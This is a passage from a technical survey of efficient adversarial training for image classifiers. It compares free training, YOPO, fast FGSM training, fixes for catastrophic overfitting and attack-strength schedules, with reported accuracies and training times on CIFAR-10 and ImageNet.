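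3. Update the weights with one gradient. With the other, move every pixel value by the full budget ε in its harmful direction, then clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m passes in total.
5. Go on to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

The method trains on each batch of images m times in a row, so it goes through the data only 1/m as many times to keep total computation equal to ordinary training. Each perturbation is slightly out of date because the weights change at the same time. The repetition could also make the network forget earlier images. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with ordinary training and found little harm at small m. Even at m = 16, clean accuracy stayed above that of a network adversarially trained with PGD-7.

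On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and m = 8, free training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. It reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy against PGD-20. Its clean accuracy was about a point lower than that of the PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues, and its accuracy against PGD-20 was about a point higher. On ImageNet, free training of a ResNet-50 took about two days on one workstation with four GPUs. At 2/255 and m = 4, the network reached 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% accuracy against PGD-50.

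Free training did less well at 4/255. It reached 31.8% accuracy against PGD-100, compared with 36.3% for PGD-2 training, and its clean accuracy was also four points lower. Shafahi and colleagues closed the gap by switching to a ResNet-152, but that took 2.4 times as long to train. By their timings, free training on the larger network takes about 30% less time than PGD-2 training on the smaller one, compared with 71% less when both use the smaller network. The larger network is also slower at inference.

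### YOPO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, a different team from the one behind DAT, start from the fact that the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. The later layers see it only through that layer's output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the image is the product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L = p\cdot\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta),\qquad p=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}$$

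Here f₀ is the first layer and p measures how the loss responds to that layer's output. Computing p takes a pass through the whole network, while the other factor needs only the first layer. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed and takes n attack steps using the first layer alone. It does this m times per batch, adds up the weight gradients from all m full passes, and then updates the weights once.

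YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 attack steps with five full passes. The approximation holds as long as p changes little during the n steps, which again requires a fairly linear loss. The paper also derives the method from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result in control theory that gives conditions for controlling a system optimally. When training is treated as a game between the weights and the perturbation, the principle links the perturbation only to the first layer's weights.

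With a Wide ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes and reached 48.0% accuracy against PGD-20. PGD-10 training and free training with m = 8 both reached 47.0%, but took 2,713 and 667 minutes respectively. Clean accuracy was between 86% and 88% for all three. Shafahi and colleagues later matched YOPO's robust accuracy by running free training with m = 10 on the same kind of network, so YOPO and free training are about equally good.

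Both look less impressive next to training with a well-tuned short attack. On the smaller ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 32.5% for PGD-3 training and 44.7% for YOPO-5-3, both against PGD-20. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the same type of network with PGD-2, using a better step size and learning-rate schedule, and reached 48.4% against a stronger attack, PGD-50 with ten random restarts. PGD-2 needs three full passes per batch, two fewer than YOPO-5-3. Much of the apparent gain from YOPO's extra steps probably came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

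### Fast adversarial training

Free training starts each attack from a perturbation made for other images. Wong and colleagues suspected that the starting point only needed to be nonzero. Their method, Fast adversarial training, draws a random starting point within the budget, takes one FGSM step of 1.25 times the budget, clips the result, and updates the weights on it.

Wong and colleagues tested FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a ResNet-18, measuring robust accuracy using PGD-50 with ten restarts. Starting FGSM from zero gave 0.0% robust accuracy, starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4%, and starting from a random point gave 44.0%. With the random start, lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised robust accuracy to 46.1%, with 83.8% clean accuracy, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.0%. Wong and colleagues called the method as effective as PGD training,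 which is generous, because PGD-7 with the same training recipe reached 50.7%, though it took 69 minutes instead of 12.

Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, whereas the original PGD-7 recipe took more than 80 hours. Most of the speed-up came from a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate. With these changes, PGD-7 also reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. Wong and colleagues' attack, which requires less computation, accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8.

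On ImageNet, fast adversarial training took 12 hours on a machine with four GPUs, while free training took 52. Robust accuracy was nearly equal at a perturbation size of 2/255 (43.4% for fast and 43.3% for free), but fast training was about a point lower at 4/255 (30.2% and 31.1%). Its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at 2/255 and 5 points lower at 4/255. Part of the time saved came from training on smaller images at first.

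Wong and colleagues also used exact verification, which can prove that no permitted change to an image will fool the network. The method is feasible only for very small networks. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, verified accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness was real in at least this small case.

### Counting passes

The table compares the methods over a nominal run of 80 epochs. One pass here means a forward and a backward pass together.

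| Method | Passes each time a batch comes up | Times through the data | Total passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 80 | 880 |

All four make the same number of weight updates. Free training uses the least compute of the robust methods only because it goes through the data ten times instead of 80. Going through the data 80 times would take 640 passes.

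The methods also need different numbers of epochs. To reach 45% accuracy against PGD, Wong and colleagues needed 10 epochs with PGD-7, 15 with FGSM and 80 with free training at m = 8, counting each replay as an epoch. That makes 80 passes per image for PGD-7, 30 for FGSM and 80 for free training. Training took 17.5, 6.3 and 17.4 minutes respectively, almost exactly in proportion to the number of passes. With a modern learning-rate schedule, free training therefore took about as long as PGD-7 on this task.

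### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named the sudden collapse in robustness that had probably defeated earlier attempts at FGSM training "catastrophic overfitting". In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, it happened around epoch 23 of 30. Within one epoch, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only accuracy against FGSM, the training attack, would think the network had improved.

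*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) used weights saved every few dozen batches to show that robust accuracy collapsed over about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy against a short attack of three small steps was also misleading, rising to 86%.

The leading explanation is that the loss stops being close to linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. An FGSM step then follows a direction that raises the loss only very close to the original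 image, so the perturbed image is harmless and the network is in effect training on clean images.

A tiny network with four filters (small pattern detectors that slide over the image) collapsed in the same way. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies small pixel noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

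Andriushchenko and Flammarion also argue that the random start helps by making the average perturbation shorter, so that the straight-line approximation holds better. Wong and colleagues had thought it helped by giving the network more varied perturbations. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed that variety by forcing every PGD perturbation to the extreme corners of the budget, robust accuracy was almost unchanged (50.6% against 50.5%). With a budget of 8/255, the average perturbation with a random start is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that smaller step and no randomness, and stopping before any collapse, gave 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start.

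Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) add in *SORA* that the network overfits to the step size. After training at 8/255 collapsed, their network resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but failed against steps of 2/255. It had lowered the loss only where the training attack landed. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it, which is an early sign of the same distortion.

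Pan argues that training moves towards such weights because the training loss barely changes along the way, so nothing in the loss pushes the weights back. Pan tested weights along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy against PGD-10 dropped by about three quarters. The measurements come from one kind of network on CIFAR-10, and Pan presents the supporting mathematics as informal.

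Other accounts of the collapse describe what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. That would fit the finding that accuracy on FGSM examples can exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation itself could reveal the label. These accounts are compatible with the loss of linearity, but it is hard to tell which describe causes and which describe symptoms.

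### What the remedies cost

Stopping before the collapse takes almost no extra computing but gives a poor network. For FGSM from a zero start, Wong and colleagues got 71.1% clean accuracy and 38.9% robust accuracy. The random start also adds no computing, but on CIFAR-10 it only raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. On ImageNet, by contrast, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, with or without a random start. At 6/255 the random start made things worse, with 0.1% robust accuracy against 20.6% for plain FGSM, although they ran each setting only once.

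Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to the training loss:

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random point within the budget. Lowering the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, or about six passes per batch by the count above, twice as many as PGD-2. The extra computation isn't worthwhile at 8/255, where GradAlign reached 47.6% against PGD-50 with ten restarts and PGD-2 reached 48.4%. It is worthwhile at 16/255, where FGSM with a random start reached 0.0%, PGD-2 averaged 9.9% because some runs collapsed, GradAlign reached 28.9%, and PGD-10 reached 33.2%.

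Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified the penalty by aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and worked better. They then found that adding noise to the images was enough without any alignment. *Make Some Noise* (2022) takes a similar approach with N-FGSM, which draws its noise from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the result. The stronger noise needs no extra passes, but it lowers clean accuracy because the network trains on images altered by more than the budget allows.

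Some methods start each attack from a saved perturbation. Zhao and colleagues describe versions that reuse the perturbation from the previous batch or from the same image in the previous epoch. Reusing perturbations from the previous epoch takes extra memory instead of extra time. For ImageNet, storing them at one byte per input value would take about 190 gigabytes.

SORA, a method from Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size during training. It compares the gradient from the attack with the gradient from the weight update, which training computes anyway, and shortens the next batch's step when the two disagree. With almost no extra computation, the same comparison can also give early warning of a gap between accuracy against PGD and accuracy against FGSM. In one run, agreement between the gradients began to fall about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly separated.

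Pan resets the weights instead. Training keeps a running average of the weights and measures accuracy against PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If that accuracy falls more than eight points below its best, the average replaces the current weights. The timing matters, since one run recovered to 50.6% accuracy against AutoAttack with a threshold of eight points but ended at 7.9% with a threshold of ten. The reset itself adds no computation, but it works only if the average stays robust, which it does not in plain FGSM training. Pan therefore adds penalties on the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images, which require a third forward pass.

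### Single-step and multi-step training on equal terms

Comparisons between these methods used to mix different networks, training recipes and tests. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) fixes the network and training settings and bans extra data. Pan used its results as baselines for his method. The table shows robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks trained for 100 epochs. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

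| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Free training | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| FGSM-PGI (saved perturbations) | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
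| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

The best single-step methods now match PGD training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceed it on the two harder datasets. Averaging the weights added six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, more than the gap between free training and the best single-step method.

This strong result does not show that extra attack steps are useless. The leading single-step method adds penalties that keep the clean and attacked outputs close, much as TRADES does, and the table has no multi-step method with such a penalty. PGD-10 might regain the lead with equally careful tuning. The time saved is also smaller than the pass counts would imply. Pan reports 1.05 hours for his method, 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about two hours for PGD.

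Reliability is harder to judge from so few runs. Half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. He notes that four clean runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In one run without the reset, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while test-set robustness disappeared, so the reset would not have triggered.

Settings that work on one dataset can also fail on another. The penalty weight Pan used for CIFAR-10 cut robust accuracy to 11.2% on CIFAR-100, and he had to search for a new value. Teymourian and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every dataset and tested SORA on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images. At 8/255, SORA reached 35.5% against AutoAttack and N-FGSM reached 1.9%. The team searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. When a single-step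 run takes half as long as PGD, a developer who needs a second run to find the right setting saves no time.

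## Strengthening the attack as the model learns

Most of the methods so far keep the attack at one strength throughout training, whereas an attack schedule usually starts weak and ends strong. Early in training, the network's weights are almost random and it is so easy to fool that a long attack should achieve little more than a short one, so the extra steps waste computing. Some researchers also argue that strong early attacks harm the network. If so, a schedule would improve robustness as well as save time, but the evidence for harm is much weaker than the evidence for wasted computing.

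### What strong early attacks do

In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 at 8/255. They then tested the finished network on adversarial examples generated against its weights from earlier epochs. It classified the examples from the early epochs about as well as unaltered images. The examples became much more effective at fooling the network around epoch 100, when the learning rate was first cut and the weights nearly stopped changing. Early attacks therefore exploit weaknesses that the finished network no longer has.

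Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, tested whether strong attacks early in training reduce robustness. They trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 120 epochs, then repeated the run with FGSM in place of PGD for the first 20 epochs. The second network was more robust. They suspect that very hard examples early in training lead a network to learn needlessly complicated features, but they did not test this. In related experiments, the benefit of starting with a weaker attack shrank as the perturbation budget fell to 2/255.

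*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2020) offers another explanation. A full PGD attack can push an image far past the decision boundary, into the region of another class. Training then has to fit, for example, a cat image that lies among truck images, which distorts the boundary for both classes. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal features of the classes overlapped heavily after PGD-20 but stayed mostly separate when the attack stopped at the first misclassification.

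### Curriculum adversarial training

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) measures difficulty by the number of attack steps and increases that number based on the model's progress on held-out images.

1. Training starts with zero attack steps, which is ordinary training.
2. After each epoch, the method measures the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly under every attack from zero steps up to the current number.
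3. If that share has not risen for ten epochs, the method restores the weights from the best epoch and adds one step.
4. On CIFAR-10 the process ends after the seven-step stage.

The ten-epoch rule requires extra computation because each of the eight stages discards its last ten epochs. Measured in passes, the discarded work equals about 45 epochs of PGD-7 training, and the attacks on held-out images add more.

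Cai and colleagues found that the network lost its robustness to weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a ResNet-50 reached almost 100% accuracy against PGD-6 after the seven-step stage but less than 10% after the nine-step stage. They therefore made up each batch from equal shares of images attacked with zero, one, two and more steps. They also rounded every pixel value to 4 bits, or 16 levels, before the network processed the image, which reduces the number of changes an attack can make.

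The table shows what each part contributed for a DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tested. These included PGD with 1 to 100 steps, attacks transferred from other networks, and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which optimises a different objective from the usual PGD loss.

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
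|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 throughout | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Curriculum | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Mixed batches | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 1.20% | 69.27% |

The whole gain depends on the rounding. Without it, the curriculum did worse than plain PGD training, and adding mixed batches left almost no robustness. The network trained with mixed batches and no rounding had learned to resist only the attacks it trained on. It classified 73% of images correctly under attacks of up to seven steps and 1.2% under the full set of attacks.

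The 69% figure is probably too high. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, which can cause gradient masking, and Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that broke rounding as a stand-alone defence. When Wang and colleagues later compared defences on a Wide ResNet, the curriculum reached 77.4% clean accuracy, 46.1% against PGD-20 and 42.3% against C&W. The original PGD network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3%, 45.8% and 46.8% on the same measures.

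### Dynamic adversarial training

The number of steps is a poor measure of strength. The same seven steps may reach the worst perturbation for one image and overshoot it for another. Dynamic adversarial training, the method of Wang and colleagues, instead measures how close each attack has come to a maximum of the loss. Their measure is the first-order stationary condition:

$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle x-x^k,\ \nabla_x L(x^k)\rangle=\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\ \nabla_x L(x^k)\rangle$$

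x⁰ is the original image, xᵏ is the image after k attack steps, and L is the loss for the current weights. The angle brackets denote a dot product. The first expression estimates how much more the loss would rise if the attack moved from xᵏ to the best point in the budget, assuming the loss is linear between the two points.

The second expression is easy to compute because it splits into one term per pixel value. Suppose the budget is 8 and the gradient for some pixel value is positive, so raising that value raises the loss. If the attack has raised the value by 8, it cannot raise it further, and the term is zero. If it has raised the value by only 2, the term is 6 times the gradient. If it has lowered the value by 8, the term is 16 times the gradient.

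The sum is zero only when every pixel value either is at the harmful edge of the budget or has a zero gradient. No small permitted change would then raise the loss noticeably, so the attack has found a local maximum or at least a flat spot. If the loss is concave (curved downwards everywhere) within the budget, it never rises above its straight-line estimate, so c is an upper limit on how much loss the attack has missed, and a value near zero means the attack is nearly optimal. Real networks do not meet this condition exactly. A network with gradient masking could also score near zero because its gradients vanish, even though a stronger attack would succeed.

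Wang and colleagues found that the measure c tracked attack strength well on an adversarially trained 8-layer network. When they sorted PGD-10 examples into 20 groups by c, accuracy fell steadily as c approached zero.

The threshold for c starts at 0.5, falls linearly to zero by epoch 100 of 120, and stays there. PGD runs for at most ten steps, stopping early on an image once its c value drops below the threshold. In the last 20 epochs, practically every image therefore gets all ten steps.

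With the 8-layer network at 8/255, dynamic training raised clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2% and accuracy against PGD-20 from 40.0% to 42.4%. On the Wide ResNet it reached 85.0% clean accuracy, 48.7% against PGD-20 and 47.3% against C&W. This Wide ResNet was 2.9 points more accurate than the network of Mądry and colleagues against PGD-20 but only 0.5 points more accurate against C&W, and its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

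### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues object that curriculum and dynamic training have no principled way to decide when to raise the difficulty, so a developer has to tune the sequence by hand. Their friendly adversarial training uses the network's predictions to decide. Among the perturbations that make the network misclassify the input by some margin, it looks for the one with the lowest loss.

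After each PGD step, the method checks whether the network still classifies the image correctly. If it does, the attack continues, up to a maximum that is usually ten steps. Once the network gets the image wrong, the attack takes τ more steps and stops, with τ between 0 and 3. One or two steps are often enough at the start of training, and the average rises without a preset schedule as the network becomes harder to fool. In the experiments, the average also jumped slightly at epochs 60 and 90, when cuts in the learning rate made the network more robust.

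On a Wide ResNet-32-10 trained at 8/255, friendly training reached 89.3% clean accuracy, 46.1% against PGD-20 and 46.8% against C&W. Mądry and colleagues obtained the same robustness with two points less clean accuracy. Because the perturbations stay near the decision boundary, the method also works with larger perturbation budgets. Training at 16/255 gave 87.0% clean accuracy and 49.9% against PGD-20. Added to TRADES, it gave 86.6% and 56.0%, compared with 84.9% and 56.6% for TRADES alone.

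### Schedules that save computing

Suppose the number of PGD steps rises evenly from 1 to 10 over training. The average is 5.5 steps, so each image takes an average of 6.5 passes per epoch, including the weight update. Using PGD-10 throughout takes 11, so the schedule saves about 41%. Measured in forward passes, with two for each attack step and three for the weight update, the saving is 39%. An evenly rising schedule that starts from one step always saves less than half, because its average attack is more than half as long as the final one.

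Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, use this kind of schedule:

$$K_t=K_{\min}+(K_{\max}-K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

K_t is the number of steps in epoch t of T, and α_t is the step size. The total distance, K_t α_t, stays fixed at τ (unrelated to the τ of friendly training). On CIFAR-10, τ was 20/255 and the number of steps rose from 2 to 10, so the step size fell from 10/255 to 2/255.

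Ye and colleagues used optimal control theory to help choose a rising schedule for the number of attack steps. They let the step count vary throughout training and added a fixed penalty for each step. In a one-dimensional toy problem that they could solve exactly, the best step count rises during training because the loss becomes steeper around the data. *Amata* uses a straight-line approximation of that solution.

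They also ran the competing schedules on the same hardware, with a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD-20 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75% | 0.0% | 2,100 s |
| PGD-2 | 90.16% | 31.70% | 6,913 s |
| PGD-10 | 85.27% | 47.31% | 23,108 s |
| Friendly | 89.30% | 41.34% | 14,586 s |
| Dynamic | 85.29% | 47.75% | 26,127 s |
| *Amata*, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 14,309 s |

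*Amata* took 38% less time than PGD-10, close to the 36% expected from the pass count, with no loss of robustness. Dynamic training took 13% longer than PGD-10. Its algorithm keeps attacking a batch until every image in it has passed the threshold, so one slow image can cancel the time saved on the others. Friendly training was about as fast as *Amata* but six points less robust than PGD-10, a much worse result than Zhang and colleagues reported for their larger network.

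The idea also applies to free adversarial training. On ImageNet, Ye and colleagues raised the number of times each batch is replayed from 2 to 4 during training. The network reached 30% robust accuracy in 948 minutes, compared with 1,318 for ordinary free training. After full training, it had 59.7% clean accuracy and 31.0% accuracy against PGD-50, compared with 60.6% and 31.3% for ordinary free training.

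Gupta and colleagues use a blunter schedule. They train on unaltered images until the training loss levels off, coming within a set percentage of its average over the preceding epochs, and then switch to PGD-10. On the Wide ResNet, this cut training time from 14.7 hours to 7.8, while clean accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.9% and accuracy against PGD-100 from 46.5% to 47.4%. Judging by their timings, the switch came after roughly 85 of 155 epochs. Robust accuracy was almost zero before the switch and rose quickly after it. When they switched only after the first cut in the learning rate, both accuracies were lower, because the weights could no longer move far enough to adapt.

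*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) uses a single-step attack in the early phase instead. The network trains on single-step examples at 4/255 for 70 epochs, then on PGD examples until epoch 78. If the later attack is PGD-10, the run takes about 230 passes per image instead of the 860 that 78 epochs of PGD-10 would need.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind dynamic adversarial training, returned to the delayed attack in *Ignition Phase*. They used ordinary training for the first 20 of 100 epochs and PGD-20 at 8/255 for the rest. With a ResNet-50, an ordinary epoch took 19 seconds and an adversarial one 124, so total training time fell by 17%. Ten ordinary epochs would save 8% and thirty would save 25%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.2% to 73.0%, and accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 36.23% to 36.21%. On CIFAR-100,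 AutoAttack accuracy dropped from 16.6% to 16.2%.

Robust accuracy was 40.1% with either no ordinary epochs or 30, but it fell to 36.8% with 50 and 35.1% with 60. A much longer delay worked for Gupta and colleagues, perhaps because the network needs a high learning rate left over for the adversarial phase. They kept theirs high until epoch 100, whereas the *Ignition Phase* runs lowered it gradually from the start, to about a third by epoch 60. AdvXL, a two-stage method, applies the same weak-first order to far larger collections of images.

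### Tuning the schedule

All of these methods require choosing settings. Dynamic training needs a starting threshold and an epoch at which it reaches zero, delayed training needs a rule for when the loss has levelled off, and friendly training still needs τ. The simplest schedules are the easiest to justify in this respect, since *Amata* needs only a first and a last step count beyond the usual attack settings, and any delay between 10% and 30% of training worked about equally well in the *Ignition Phase* runs.

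Tuning settings other than the schedule matters even more. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) varied weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the accuracy of a Wide ResNet-34-10 from 49.5% to 56.6% against PGD-10, and from 46.4% to 52.2% against AutoAttack, both at 8/255. The papers on curriculum, dynamic and friendly training used three different values of weight decay, so differences of two or three points between their results are weak evidence about the schedules.

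Feedback from training can also choose the attack. A bandit rule, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, balances repeating the best choice so far against trying the others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, apply such a rule to 21 kinds of attack. Three limit the size of pixel changes in different ways, one uses a model of human perception, and the other 17 imitate effects such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. Each update uses one attack, and each attack v has the score

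$$\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

N_v counts how often the rule has chosen attack v, and N is the total over all attacks. The reward R_v is high if the loss under attack v has been falling quickly over the attack's recent uses. It also includes the changes in loss under the other attacks, with credit divided according to how often the rule chose each attack in the meantime. The second term is large for attacks that the rule has seldom tried, so the rule keeps trying all of them. The chance of choosing an attack is proportional to its score times a weight set by the developer.

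The method fine-tunes an already robust network for ten epochs. This took about 2,400 seconds, compared with about 47,000 for running all 21 attacks at every update. Nearly all the time saved comes from running one attack per update, so choosing attacks at random took the same time. On CIFAR-10, the rule reached 85.3% clean accuracy and a weighted average of 51.8% across the attacks, compared with 84.6% and 51.4% for random choice and 84.4% and 52.1% for the best method that ran every attack. The 0.4-point gain over random choice is about the size of the variation between runs. On SVHN the gain was larger, at 57.8% against 55.9%. Wang and colleagues report using AutoAttack, but it covers only limits on pixel changes and not fog or blur, so the averages are harder to judge than a normal AutoAttack score.

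### Whether weak training fails against strong attacks

A network that trains mostly on weak attacks may resist only weak attacks, as the 1.2% result for the curriculum with mixed batches showed. The papers that introduced the curriculum, dynamic, friendly, annealed and delayed schedules tested them with PGD and, in most cases, C&W, but not with AutoAttack. PGD is a lenient test. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops finding higher losses, while a version with an adaptive one keeps improving.

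Later comparisons did use AutoAttack, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The ranges cover different settings of the same schedule.

| Schedule | Tested by | Clean accuracy, without and with the schedule | AutoAttack accuracy, without and with the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Pang and colleagues | 82.5%, 85.7–86.6% | 48.5%, 46.0–46.6% |
| Budget rising from zero over the first 10 to 20 epochs | Pang and colleagues | 82.5%, 82.6–82.8% | 48.5%, 48.2–48.5% |
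| Curriculum | Wang and colleagues | 71.0%, 73.0% | 35.7%, 34.6% |
| 20 ordinary epochs first | Wang and colleagues | 71.0%, 72.4% | 35.7%, 36.6% |

Friendly training lost 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack but less than one under PGD-10, so a PGD test misses most of the loss. It stops its attacks early right up to the last epoch, and the network never trains on the worst perturbations of the images it gets wrong. Friendly training still gained about four points of clean accuracy for two of robust accuracy, a better trade-off than lowering the TRADES weight gave, although the networks and attacks differ.

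The objection is weaker against schedules that finish at full strength. Raising the budget gradually changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This also counts against the claim that strong early attacks do harm, because avoiding them brought no gain. The 0.9-point gain from 20 epochs of ordinary training is weak evidence for that claim, since the same PGD baseline scored between 35.7% and 36.3% in different tables of the *Ignition Phase* paper, and the gain disappeared in one of them.

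Those baselines are also weak. Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, a smaller network. The *Ignition Phase* runs used the Adam optimiser, which lowered Pang and colleagues' result by 4.5 points and may explain part of the gap. A delay that doesn't reduce robustness at 36% might reduce it at 48%, where there is more to lose. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to try their schedule on ImageNet, where skipping the attack for 20 epochs would save far more hours than on CIFAR-10.

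## Training on hundreds of millions of images with a weak first stage

Most attack schedules use weak early attacks to shorten training on a small, fixed dataset. In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues used them in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* to make training on far more images practical. Their method, AdvXL, trained a classifier with about a billion weights on more than a billion web images and raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet by over eleven points. Their team is separate from those that developed the schedules above, but it includes Cihang Xie, who led the 2018 ImageNet run on 128 GPUs.

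### Small networks and small datasets

By 2023 ordinary training had produced image networks with 22 billion weights, while the largest adversarially trained ones had about 200 million. Most robustness research had used ResNet-50 or smaller networks, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Singh, Croce and Hein criticized this lack of scale in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, a year before AdvXL.

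Wang and colleagues suspected that the small scale was holding robustness back, and there were already signs of this. RobustBench, from Croce and colleagues, includes ImageNet models of two designs, Swin (a transformer) and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network), that one team trained in base and large sizes with the same recipe. The large versions have a little over twice as many weights. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy rose from 56.2% for the base version to 59.6% for the large one with Swin, and from 55.8% to 58.5% with ConvNeXt. On CIFAR-10, record holders had started adding 50 million generated images to the training set.

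The obstacle was compute, because the larger web datasets have about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet, and PGD-3 requires about four times as much computation per image as standard training.

### The two stages

AdvXL mostly trains vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, 16 or 14 pixels wide, and its compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image has 196 patches and a 112 by 112 image has 49, so halving the image's width and height cuts the compute to about a quarter.

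1. In the first stage, the network trains on images of 112 by 112 pixels with PGD-1, a single step of 4/255. The smallest runs process 256 million images, or 200 epochs of ImageNet. The largest process 5.12 billion, with images of 84 by 84 pixels and two attack steps.
2. In the second stage, the network trains on 38.4 million full-size ImageNet images with PGD-3, which is 30 epochs.
3. The two record-setting networks also had a short final stage on 6.4 million images of 336 by 336 pixels.

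By the K+1 rule, training on a small image with one attack step takes half the compute of an ordinary training step on a full-size image. Training on a full-size image with PGD-3 takes four times the compute of that ordinary step, so each second-stage image takes eight times the compute of a first-stage image.

### Captions in place of labels

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the usual loss does not apply. AdvXL uses the loss from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with texts. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, a text encoder does the same for each caption, and the loss is low when the two lists for a matching pair are similar:

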